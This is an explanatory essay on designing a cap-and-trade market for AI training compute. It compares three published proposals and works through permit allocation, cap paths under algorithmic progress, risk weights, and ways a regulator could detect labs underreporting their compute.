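# Tradable permits for AI training compute when monitoring is noisy and enforcement is limited: designing the market, allocating the permits and simulating the result

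## What a compute permit market is and who has proposed one

A compute permit market is a proposed way to limit how much computing power AI companies use to train their largest models. A regulator sets a total for the year, divides it into permits and lets companies trade them. Training a bigger model requires more permits, and once the regulator has handed them all out, a company can get more only from a rival, which then trains less. The idea comes from cap-and-trade, which the European Union has used since 2005 to limit carbon emissions. As with emissions, the limit holds only if the regulator can find out how much each company used, and a company short of permits has a reason to hide some of its use.

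Training is the stage in which a developer makes a model by repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second. Running a finished model to answer users' requests, called inference, also takes FLOP, so any permit scheme must specify whether it covers inference.

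Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that training a state-of-the-art model takes close to 10^27 FLOP. They also estimate, from 2.5 billion prompts a day and an assumed model size, that OpenAI uses about that much compute on inference every year. If this is roughly right, a cap on training compute would not cover a large part of a leading company's compute use.

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, gives the usual reason for regulating compute rather than what the finished model can do. Judging a model's capabilities is subjective, while compute runs on physical chips in data centres, and cloud providers already log and bill it by the chip-hour. A regulator would also have few places to check, because few firms can afford the compute. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a company competing with the leaders needs tens of billions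 of dollars in chips alone.

Counting the compute used in training requires knowing how many chips ran, for how long, and at what average speed. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Then about 2,900 chips running for 100 days do 10^25 FLOP. Christoph compares this with measuring carbon at the smokestack. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a bill for chip-hours shows the number of chips and the time, but not the speed or whether the chips were training a model or serving one. A company that owns its data centres also measures its own use. And compute is only a stand-in for harm, as Christoph acknowledges, though it is easier to count.

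### One compliance year

The market in this example and its numbers are invented. It has three labs, A, B and C. Each permit allows its holder to use 10^25 FLOP of training compute within the year, and the regulator sets the cap at 150 permits, or 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The regulator also sets a coverage threshold, the size of training run above which a lab needs permits, so that a university group training a small model doesn't need any.

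Next the regulator issues the permits. In an *auction*, it sells them to the highest bidders. The money goes to the public, and a lab with no history can bid on equal terms. Under *grandfathering*, the regulator gives labs free permits in proportion to their past compute use. Established labs keep the value of the permits, and a newcomer has to buy permits to enter. Under *hybrid allocation*, the regulator gives some permits free and auctions the rest, in shares it chooses and can change over the years.

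Then the labs trade. Say A holds 50 permits and wants to train a model that needs 60, while C has 10 that it values less than A does. A buys them, both labs are better off, and the total is still 150. This is the appeal of trading: compute moves to the lab that will pay most for it, and nobody adds any. (Whether the lab that will pay most is the one the public would want to have it is another matter.)

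At the end of the year, each lab reports its training compute. Lab A reports 6 × 10^26 FLOP, exactly what its 60 permits allow. The regulator can compare the report with its own measurements, which come from sources such as electricity meters or chip logs and contain some error. If A actually used 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the extra three permits' worth is *hidden compute*, which is compute that a lab used without a permit and left out of its report.

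An audit may or may not find A's violation. If the regulator proves it, A pays a fine, which has to be large enough to make up for the violations that audits miss. The labs then surrender permits to match their compute, and the regulator cancels them. Some schemes let a lab bank (save) unused permits for a later period. If B and C were honest and used all their permits, the true total for the year is 153 permits' worth of compute against a cap of 150, but a regulator who missed the extra three would see full compliance.

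### Three proposals

Christoph's proposal is a short article that the World Economic Forum published in February 2026 as his own view, not the Forum's. Bornstein and Bedi wrote an academic position paper with a small mathematical model. The most ambitious version is a passage in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a long scenario by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors. In the scenario, governments delay superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. *AI 2040*, the group's July 2026 post announcing the scenario, recommends this course but does not predict that governments will take it.

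| | Christoph | AI Futures Project | Bornstein and Bedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cap limits | Compute for high-stakes training runs | Production of chips and robots, up to fourfold growth a year | Power for inference; training stays free |
| Who gets the permits | No full rule; auctions appear as a source of revenue | The highest bidder | Existing companies, free, by an efficiency benchmark |
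| How it enforces | Random audits, escalating penalties | Monitored data centres and industrial zones, inspections | Harsh penalties, no audit design |

Only Christoph's cap applies to training compute. In his proposal, the regulator would identify high-stakes runs by their size and by signs of what the model can do, then scale each developer's permit requirement by a risk multiplier that reflects its safeguards. He acknowledges that a developer can evade the rule by splitting one large job into pieces that each stay under the threshold.

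The Plan A scenario caps machines instead. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which countries confine AI-enabled industry to monitored special economic zones and let the production of robots and compute grow at most fourfold a year. This cap is very loose by ordinary standards, allowing 64 times the output after three years, but it still binds, and a permit for a single robot costs about $200,000. *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests the price would be even higher. The American limit for 2032 is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the scenario, give a limit of one doubling a year, but this seems to refer to the growth of the economy, and the fourfold figure to the output of machines.

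A permit to build a chip is probably easier to enforce than a permit to use one, because the regulator can count chips as they leave the factory. But a permit to build covers every later use of the chip. A lab could put all its chips into a single training run without breaking the market's rules, so the scenario needs the separate limits on AI progress that it includes.

Bornstein and Bedi deliberately leave out training. They fear that a cap on development would be unrealistic and would damage research, and their aims are lower emissions and more room for small companies. Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that came close to the best models' performance at a fraction of the cost while American export rules restricted its access to chips. They take this as evidence that scarcity makes companies efficient. The same example is a problem for anyone who wants a cap on training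 compute to hold back capabilities, because a lab that gets more out of each FLOP can stay within the cap and still advance.

#### Who gets the permits

Christoph leaves allocation mostly open, saying that developers "obtain" permits and mentioning auctions only as a way to pay for audits and evaluation in countries that lack the capacity. In the scenario, by contrast, permits go to the highest bidder, holders trade them freely, and the state pays out the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, quote that passage and treat the scheme as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. Ownership of the machines stays concentrated, and only the proceeds are spread. They add that selling the permit before anyone builds the machine makes the charge harder to evade.

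The equivalence is fine for their question, which is inequality, but it hides the difference that matters most when designing a cap. A tax fixes the price and lets the quantity vary, while a permit market tries to fix the quantity and lets the price vary.

An international auction also needs a prior agreement on how much each country may auction. *Plan A by AI 2040* sees no natural split between the United States and China, and expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Equal shares per head would shrink China's lead. The United States would object to shares based on what each country already has, which is a form of grandfathering where the latecomer is a country.

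Bornstein and Bedi give everything away free, because they suspect that companies would otherwise move abroad. They borrow their rule, benchmarking, from carbon markets:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the FLOP the company uses, the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per FLOP, and the assistance factor is a correction that the regulator can leave at 1. The scheme is meant to reward efficiency. If two companies each have 100 units of output and the benchmark is 1 (invented figures again), both get 100 allowances. One company needs only 0.8 of an allowance per unit and can sell 20. The other needs 1.25, so it must buy 25 or cut back.

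The total number of allowances, however, rises and falls with output, so the scheme is closer to an efficiency standard with trading than to a cap. If both companies double their output, the formula gives them twice the allowances, unless the regulator lowers the benchmark. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies improve, and total FLOP to fall with it, but the fall in total FLOP doesn't follow from their formula. If the benchmark and the power a company needs per FLOP both drop by a tenth, its allowances cover as much compute as before.

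They do prove how a single company would respond. If the company uses x units of compute, its loss from having a weaker model is x^(−k), where k is a positive number that sets how quickly the gains from extra compute shrink. Each unit of compute also costs a in electricity, cooling and so on. The sum of the two is lowest at x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If each unit also uses up an allowance with a market price of b, the best choice drops to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, for example, compute falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

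That answer does not depend on the number of free allowances. The number determines whether the company ends up selling or buying, but using a free allowance costs as much as using a bought one, because either way the company gives up the chance to sell it. Bornstein and Bedi take the price b as given, though in a real market the cap would determine it. They have therefore shown that putting a price on compute reduces its use, as a tax would, but not that the market hits a target. Their model also assumes that the company never cheats.

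#### Who checks

Their yearly cycle has the same gap. It runs from benchmark to allowances to trading and banking, with no step for checking reports. Bornstein and Bedi want harsh penalties for companies that exceed their allowances, and they would let the regulator cut a violator's assistance factor the following year, but both measures depend on detecting the violation. Christoph does propose random audits, with the good criterion that complying should cost less than evading. He gives no audit rate or fine, so a reader can't tell whether his scheme would meet it.

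The Plan A scenario relies on physical control, with much the same monitoring for its special economic zones as for its data centres. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions more than a dozen supplements on implementation, one of which the AI Futures Project devotes to verification. A companion post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, lists registration and inspection requirements for chip factories, buyers and data centres. Its author guesses, without much confidence, that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent.

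Some chips would presumably escape any such system. If 1.5% did (an assumed figure, for illustration), that would be 15,000 of every million chips. At the speed assumed earlier, those 15,000 chips would do about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, or five permits' worth of hidden compute in the three-lab market. Whether that matters depends on how much compute a covert project needs, and *Plan A by AI 2040* describes the scenario's guesses about this as plausible but uncertain.

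### What governments have done, and why compute futures are something else

All three proposals come from outside government. Governments have used FLOP counts in rules for monitoring, and Bornstein and Bedi cite the European Union's AI legislation and a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A FLOP threshold in such rules places duties on the developer of any model above it, but does not limit the industry's total compute or create anything to trade.

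The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) backs a different kind of compute market, a financial one modelled on the spot and forward markets for commodities. The broadcaster CNA reported that on 19 August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives, asked for public comment on compute derivatives, including the risk of manipulation. Its chairman, Michael Selig, argued that America needs such a market to win the AI race, a purpose nearly opposite to that of a cap on compute.

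A compute future is a contract on the price of renting chips at a later date. Suppose a lab will need 7 million chip-hours next spring and buys futures for that amount at $2 per chip-hour. If the rental price has risen to $2.50 by then, the lab pays the higher price for its chips but collects 50 cents per chip-hour on the futures, or $3.5 million in total. Whoever sold the futures loses the same amount. The futures protect the lab against a price rise but don't limit how many chips anyone can rent. An exchange can create as many contracts as traders are willing to enter, whereas the regulator in the three-lab market issues only 150 permits.

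Under a permit market, a lab would pay separately for chips and for the right to train on them. When the regulator tightens the cap, permits become scarcer and their price rises. Demand for training chips falls, so chip rental prices should, if anything, drop, though perhaps only slightly if the freed chips are used for inference. Someone who estimated the cost of a cap from the price of chip rental futures could therefore easily get the sign wrong.

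## Choosing what a permit counts and setting the cap

Before a regulator can issue 150 permits, it has to decide what a permit counts and who must hold one. A loose definition can make even a low cap ineffective, because labs will move their work to whatever the permits don't cover.

### The unit

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain detailed official rules for counting training compute, including a formula for estimating it from hardware:

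C = N × L × H × U

A training run uses N × L × H × U FLOP, where N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak they reach. A permit for chips owned limits only N, and a permit for chip-hours limits N × L. A FLOP permit limits the whole product, so the regulator needs all four numbers to check compliance.

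Counting FLOP is worth the extra work because chips get faster. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives Nvidia's A100 chip a peak of 312 trillion operations a second, and the Commission uses 989 trillion for its successor, the H100. At equal utilisation, a lab that replaces A100s with H100s gets 3.2 times the training compute from the same chip-hours. The regulator could publish a conversion factor for each chip, but it would then effectively be counting FLOP. Labs can also speed up training by using shorter, less precise numbers. That would let them do more training under a cap on chip-hours, but not under a FLOP cap that counts every operation equally whatever its precision, as the Commission tells developers to do. Counting chips is easier still but, as with the Plan A permits, leaves open how a lab uses the chips.

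A FLOP permit can apply to each training run or to a lab's total for the year, and the choice greatly affects how much compute the permits cover. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. About $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, data generation and other research. The estimate covers one company in one year, but if OpenAI is typical, permits for final runs would cover about a tenth of a lab's development compute by cost. A yearly total would cover much more, but labs would then need permits for small experiments too, including experiments on safety, and the regulator would have to set a higher cap to allow the same number of finished models.

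Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also prefer to regulate the company rather than the model, mainly because training methods change faster than a legal definition of a model can. They would apply risk rules, rather than permits, to any company whose yearly spending on AI research or compute exceeds a threshold.

The three-lab market combines both. A lab enters the scheme when one of its runs passes the coverage threshold, and from then on it needs permits for all its training compute in the year.

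### Who holds the permit

Christoph would have the developer hold the permits. This makes sense because the developer chooses the size of the run and profits from it, so it should be the one weighing the permit price. It also has the most to gain from underreporting.

A cloud provider has its own billing records and less reason to hide a customer's use. GovAI's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* argues for controlling compute through cloud providers rather than chip sales, because a provider can limit the quantity of compute and suspend access at any time. But a developer can rent from several providers. If the threshold is 10 permits and a developer trains a 24-permit model in three equal stages on three clouds, each provider sees only an 8-permit run, which is below the threshold. The largest developers also own data centres, where the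 provider and the developer are the same company.

Requiring chip owners to hold the permits would cover both rented and owned chips. But owners who rent out chips would have to know whether each customer is training a model or serving one, and would probably charge extra for the risk of misjudging this.

The developer should probably hold the permits, while whoever runs the chips files a separate report. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the largest data centres give auditors detailed, anonymised usage reports. It would also let only companies that comply accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, which would give the regulator a sanction besides fines.

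### How existing law counts

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk", meaning risk of serious harm across society, unless its provider (the company that puts it on the European market) can show otherwise. Providers have to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. This is encouraging for a permit market, since the rule depends on labs knowing their compute needs in advance. But the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. A lab that reported using 60 permits could be off by up to about 18, which is far too much error for permits that labs buy and sell.

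California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, or 10 permits in the three-lab market. California counts the compute from the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with that of the original run. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same figure. Its sponsors added a second test, a compute cost of at least $100 million, after critics objected that falling prices would bring more and more models over the threshold.

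Deciding what to count in these totals is harder than choosing the number itself. Pre-training is the long first stage, when a model learns general abilities from a very large body of data. Post-training includes fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that the known statistical relation between compute and performance concerned pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring each round is impractical.

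The case for exempting post-training because it is small has weakened. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20% of total training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that the compute labs use to train models to reason is growing roughly tenfold every three to five months. Exempting post-training from permits would lead labs to shift still more work into it.

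The Commission's general rule is that providers count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material that another model has written. If a lab generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget.

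The Commission leaves out the compute behind distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025), would add the teacher's compute to the student's. His rule better reflects the student's capabilities. Under a cap on total compute, though, it would count the same operations twice, because the lab already surrendered permits when it trained the teacher. The exception is a teacher trained outside the scheme, such as abroad or before the scheme began, because distilling from it gives a lab capabilities that no permit covered.

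A simpler rule for a permit market would be to count each training operation once, in the year it runs. The last column of the table applies that rule.

| Compute spent on | European Commission | Keep the Future Human | Each operation once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data, with rejected samples | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Training a teacher model | Left out | Counts again for the student | Counts when the lab trains the teacher |
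| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | Left out | Counts in principle | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Left out | Left out if people discard the results | Counts |

Long training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a lab should count the repeated work twice. In a permit market it should, because the chips did the work twice. If failed work needed no permits, a lab could call a useful run a failure, and an auditor would have to prove that nothing from it went into a later model. The Commission also exempts evaluations and safety tests. Keeping that exemption seems right, although labs could hide training by labelling it as evaluation or safety testing.

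#### Changing someone else's model

Many companies start from a model that another company trained. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that in the EU, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't know or estimate the original compute, it uses a fixed threshold instead, which for models with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

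The one-third rule would be a bad fit for permits. If lab A trains a 60-permit model and releases it, another company could add almost 20 permits' worth of training without exceeding the one-third threshold. Three such companies could together add nearly 60, against a cap of 150. SB 1047 instead had a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or three permits, above which a fine-tuned version became a separate covered model. Under a cap, it would be better still to add up all the training compute a modifier uses in the year and apply the ordinary coverage threshold to that total.

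### Runs just below the threshold

Suppose that the coverage threshold is 10 permits' worth of compute, the Californian figure, and that the scheme counts each run separately. A lab would then need no permits for a run of 9.9 but 10.1 permits for a run of 10.1, so few labs would choose the larger run. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to keep their models just below such thresholds, and regulators to respond with costly investigations that add nothing to safety. The incentive is clear, though they offer no data on how often this happens.

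A lab can also split a run. For example, it can divide a 60-permit run into seven runs that each use about 8.6 permits' worth of compute, with each run after the first starting from the model the previous one produced. None of the seven runs needs a permit.

One remedy is to add up related runs. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of pre-training, or has others do on its behalf, as work on the same model. A provider that merges several models or starts from an existing one must also include the compute used to make them. The seven runs would then count as one run of 60. This works as long as the regulator can trace where each model came from, which is harder when the pieces belong to companies that claim to be unrelated.

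A yearly total makes splitting a run pointless, and the regulator doesn't have to trace which runs are related, because seven runs of 8.6 add up to about 60 either way. But Lab A could use 60 permits' worth of compute on a model before New Year and another 60 on the same model afterward, producing a 120-permit model while obeying the rules in both years. A yearly cap limits how fast labs add compute, but not how much ends up in one model. A regulator worried about the single largest model therefore needs a separate limit for each model. To enforce it, the regulator has to trace related runs and add them up.

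The regulator could also soften the cliff by requiring permits only for compute above the threshold, so that a run of 10.1 needs 0.1. If every run gets this discount, splitting runs saves even more permits than before. If each lab gets it once a year, the three labs can use 180 permits' worth of compute under a cap of 150, and a large company has a reason to set up subsidiaries. It seems better to keep the cliff and apply it to whole corporate groups. Labs A, B and C are so far above the threshold that the cliff doesn't affect their decisions.

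### Setting the cap when algorithms improve

A cap above what labs would use anyway does not constrain them. Christoph recounts that governments issued too many permits when the EU's carbon market began, the price crashed, and the market recovered only after regulators tightened the cap. Although this evidence comes from pollution, regulators could easily repeat the mistake with compute, whose growth is harder to predict. Requiring labs to report their compute use for a year before the first permits are issued would at least give the regulator a baseline.

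It then has to decide how the cap should change, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a cap of C₀ permits that never changes allows C₀ × g^t of effective compute after t years. With g = 3, the same 150 permits do the work of 450 a year later and 1,350 a year after that. If the regulator wants effective compute to grow by a chosen factor h a year, it has to set

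C_t = C₀ × (h/g)^t

Setting h = 1 holds effective compute constant. The table gives the cap in permits for two rates of progress, and for a more lenient path that lets effective compute double each year.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 2.5x, effective compute constant | 150 | 60 | 24 | 9.6 |
| Efficiency grows 3x, effective compute constant | 150 | 50 | 16.7 | 5.6 |
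| Efficiency grows 3x, effective compute doubles | 150 | 100 | 66.7 | 44.4 |

The strict paths are brutal. At 3x, the whole industry has fewer than six permits in the third year, a tenth of what lab A used for one model. And if the coverage threshold stayed at 10, a lab could use more than the entire cap in a single run without needing a permit. The threshold has to fall along with the cap, to about 0.4 of a permit by then, and this would bring many smaller developers into the scheme. (A fast-falling cap also makes saved permits very valuable.)

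The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is uncertain. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or about 2.5x a year. A rate of 3x a year corresponds to a doubling every seven and a half months. Because the difference compounds, if a regulator plans for 2.5x and the actual rate is 3x, effective compute will be 73% above target after three years and about two and a half times the target after five.

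Improvements after pre-training widen the range further. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and the improvements may come in jumps. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that AI systems that automate AI research could find more efficient designs faster. A designer should therefore test a cap path against rates well above 3x and against a fivefold gain in a single year.

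The regulator could fix the cap's path in advance, which lets labs plan, or revise it each year as evidence comes in. Revision is more accurate in principle, but labs keep their best methods secret, and they would have even less reason to publish if every disclosed improvement led to a smaller cap. As a compromise, the regulator could announce a falling path for several years and allow revisions within stated limits.

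Writers disagree even about whether thresholds should rise or fall over time. Belfield says officials intended to raise the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 American order so that it would cover only a few of the largest systems. Aguirre would let an international agency lower his limit to compensate for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold, but they would also consider raising it if models above it proved harmless or if the burden on small companies grew.

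Leaving a compute threshold unchanged is also a choice about how many models it covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The European Commission listed a review of its threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. A cap that officials must lower every year may face the same delay, which is a good argument for writing the reductions into law.

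### Weighting permits by risk

Christoph's risk multiplier enters the permit requirement as a weight:

permits needed = compute × risk weight

Independent evaluators would set the weight, partly by the risk of misuse. Christoph gives no figures, but if the weight were 0.8 for a careful developer and 1.5 for a careless one, the careful developer would need 8 permits for a training run of 10 units, each 10^25 FLOP, and the careless one would need 15.

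Lab A has a strong incentive to get a lower weight. For a 60-unit run, it would need 48 permits at a weight of 0.8 and 90 at 1.5. It would spend up to the value of 42 permits on safeguards to get the lower weight, but it might spend that money on persuading the evaluator instead.

The main objection to the multiplier is that it brings back the subjective judgements Christoph wanted to avoid by regulating compute, at the point where the most money depends on them. He replies that bank regulators face the same problem. They require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, and they accept some gaming because imperfect pricing is better than none. The comparison shows that such a system can exist, but he offers no evidence that bank risk weights track real risk well, or that AI evaluators could do as well as bank supervisors. An error in the weights also does more damage under a cap,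 because other labs can use the permits that one lab saves.

The multiplier also prevents the regulator from controlling the physical total of compute through the number of permits alone, a drawback Christoph doesn't discuss. For example, 150 permits allow 187.5 units of compute if every developer has a weight of 0.8, but only 100 if every developer has a weight of 1.5. To control the total, the regulator would have to rescale the weights each year so that they average one across all compute, and a lab's weight would then depend partly on how its rivals behave.

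Timing is also a problem, because evaluators can test a model only once it exists, while a lab needs to know before training how many permits it will need. Evaluators could judge the developer's security and past conduct before training, then refund some permits if the finished model passes its tests. Using only two or three published permit weights would leave less to dispute, though labs near a boundary between weights would dispute it harder.

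### Compute as a stand-in for risk

A multiplier matters more as the link between compute and risk weakens, which has been happening. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that OpenAI trained further to reason through problems and that also spends more time on each answer. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics test. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although it isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. At that rate, a model that needed 60 permits would need fewer than six more for the reasoning training, even though the resulting product would be very different.

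Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar point about o1-mini, a smaller model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. They also know of no finding that models above that threshold are especially likely to be dangerous.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that critics expect too much of the thresholds. Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter, to pick out the models that regulators should examine. Other tests would then decide what each developer has to do. A rough measure is enough for a first filter, provided that regulators can obtain it early and check it from outside. Capability tests don't give results early enough. Epoch AI criticizes compute thresholds, but it also expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute.

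This argument works well for a reporting threshold but less well for a permit market. If a filter catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork, whereas a binding cap stops someone from training. Heim and Koessler themselves say that compute alone should generally not determine the final restrictions, though they would accept precautionary ones that the regulator can later lift. A cap could be such a restriction if the law required regular reviews.

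A better defence of a cap is that gains that take little compute at first tend to take more later. Reasoning training produced large improvements while it used little compute, but at the growth rate Epoch AI reports, it could soon make up most of a leading model's training compute. A cap that counts reasoning training would then bind again.

Training permits do not cover the compute a model uses after training, yet labs can get better answers from a finished model by running it longer on each question or giving it tools. Aguirre therefore pairs his training limit of 10^27 FLOP with a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a system, which is about 250,000 chips working at once at the chip speed assumed earlier.

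## Measuring compute when reports can be false

In the three-lab market, lab A reported 60 permits' worth of training compute but used 63. To detect this, the regulator needs evidence that A doesn't control and that is precise enough to distinguish 63 from 60.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check. The paper rates 20 hardware-based tools for governing AI by how close they are to use. A "currently deployable" tool already has working versions, a "near-term" tool needs engineering but no new research, a tool that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" tool is only a concept. The ratings are based on a review of published work, not on tests, and do not cover how accurately the tools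 measure.

| Evidence | What it measures | Who holds it | Main gap | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Chip types, chip-hours, power, network traffic | Cloud provider | Chips the lab owns; use at other providers | Currently deployable |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job is AI training | Cloud provider | Customers who try to evade it | Currently deployable with cooperative customers |
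| Electricity use | Energy used by a whole site | Utility and site operator | What the energy was for | Currently deployable, for coarse detection |
| Chip register | Number, type and owner of chips | Regulator | What the chips are doing | Near-term |
| On-site inspection | Equipment present on the day | Inspectors | Every other day | Currently deployable |
| Metering in the chip | Operations performed | Chip operator or regulator | No version that resists tampering | Requires R&D |
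| Outside estimates | Compute for a published model | Independent researchers | Unpublished models and experiments | Not rated |

### Records that already exist

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers could probably use their billing and usage records to work out what type of job a customer is running and how much compute it has used, without reading the customer's code. A permit regulator mainly needs those two facts. Finding out finer details, such as which data a model was trained on, would require access to the code and data.

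The records cover only the provider's own data centres. Heim and colleagues would therefore treat a company that runs its own chips as a provider too, so that it can't escape the rules by calling its use internal. This closes the legal gap, but the regulator then gets its records from the company it is checking.

A provider can separate training from other work with software that classifies jobs by their power use, network traffic and how hard the chips and their memory are working. Ansari reports that such classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. This is the only accuracy figure the paper gives for any of the evidence in the table, and it measures the share of jobs classified correctly rather than the share of FLOP. If one job in a hundred accounts for half of a lab's compute, a classifier can be right about the other 99 and still miss half the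 compute. The figure also comes from cooperative settings, and researchers have not systematically tested what happens when customers disguise their jobs.

Ansari also summarises a game-theoretic analysis of detection, published by the research organisation RAND. RAND proposes another signal, the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result, which is the basic step in a neural network. It also shows that a provider who looks only for large jobs can miss a large total made up of small ones. It therefore recommends combining compute thresholds with checks on who the customer is and what it intends, because those checks work for jobs of any size.

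Electricity is harder to hide, and sites already meter it, but the regulator has to convert energy into FLOP. Suppose each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. At the chip speed assumed earlier, one permit's worth of compute takes about 9.7 gigawatt-hours, so a site that used 600 gigawatt-hours in a year could have done about 62 permits' worth. If the lab had quietly installed chips that do twice as much compute per unit of energy, the site could have done about 123 permits' worth with the same electricity.

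Nor can a meter tell AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training, and considers such a study necessary before regulators base decisions on it. For now, electricity is most useful as a ceiling on what a site could have done, and for finding sites that nobody declared. (Infrared imaging from a distance can help with the second, because data centres give off a lot of heat.)

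### Accounting for every chip-hour

A chip register would give each advanced chip an identity number and follow it from the factory to the scrapyard. This is practical because few factories make such chips. According to Ansari, there were fewer than two dozen in 2023. The regulator could confirm a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers, since no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Inspectors can also visit sites and count chips. This already works, but it takes a lot of labour and inspectors can't do it continuously.

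A chip register shows the most computing the chips could have done, but not what they were used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs its chips' activities, lets a verifier check the log, and then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

Suppose lab A has 80,000 registered chips. Running all year at the speed assumed earlier, they can do about 101 permits' worth of compute. A logs 60 permits' worth of training and 38 of serving users, which leaves at most three unaccounted for. If the log is accurate, A can be hiding at most three permits' worth of training. But suppose A actually used 63 for training and 35 for serving, and logged three permits' worth of training as serving.

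The regulator can catch this by re-running a random sample of the serving entries to see whether they produce the recorded outputs. Three of the 38 permits' worth of entries are false, or 7.9%. If the entries are of equal size and every check is conclusive, 36 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a false entry. This method has a big advantage over the others because it doesn't need a precise measurement of A's total.

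A mismatch on re-running a job used to prove little, because chips round their results in ways that can make two runs of the same job differ slightly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software simulating the chip can predict and reproduce the rounding exactly. The result is for inference, and A claimed that its false entries were inference.

### Meters in the chip and taps on the network

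A meter in each chip would measure operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for FLOP, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's low-level software can tamper with them. Ansari suggests adapting these counters for domestic rules where providers cooperate, and developing a sealed "guarantee processor" beside the chip for international agreements. Adapting the counters may be cheap, but a lab that saves a permit for every 10^25 FLOP it conceals is unlikely to cooperate.

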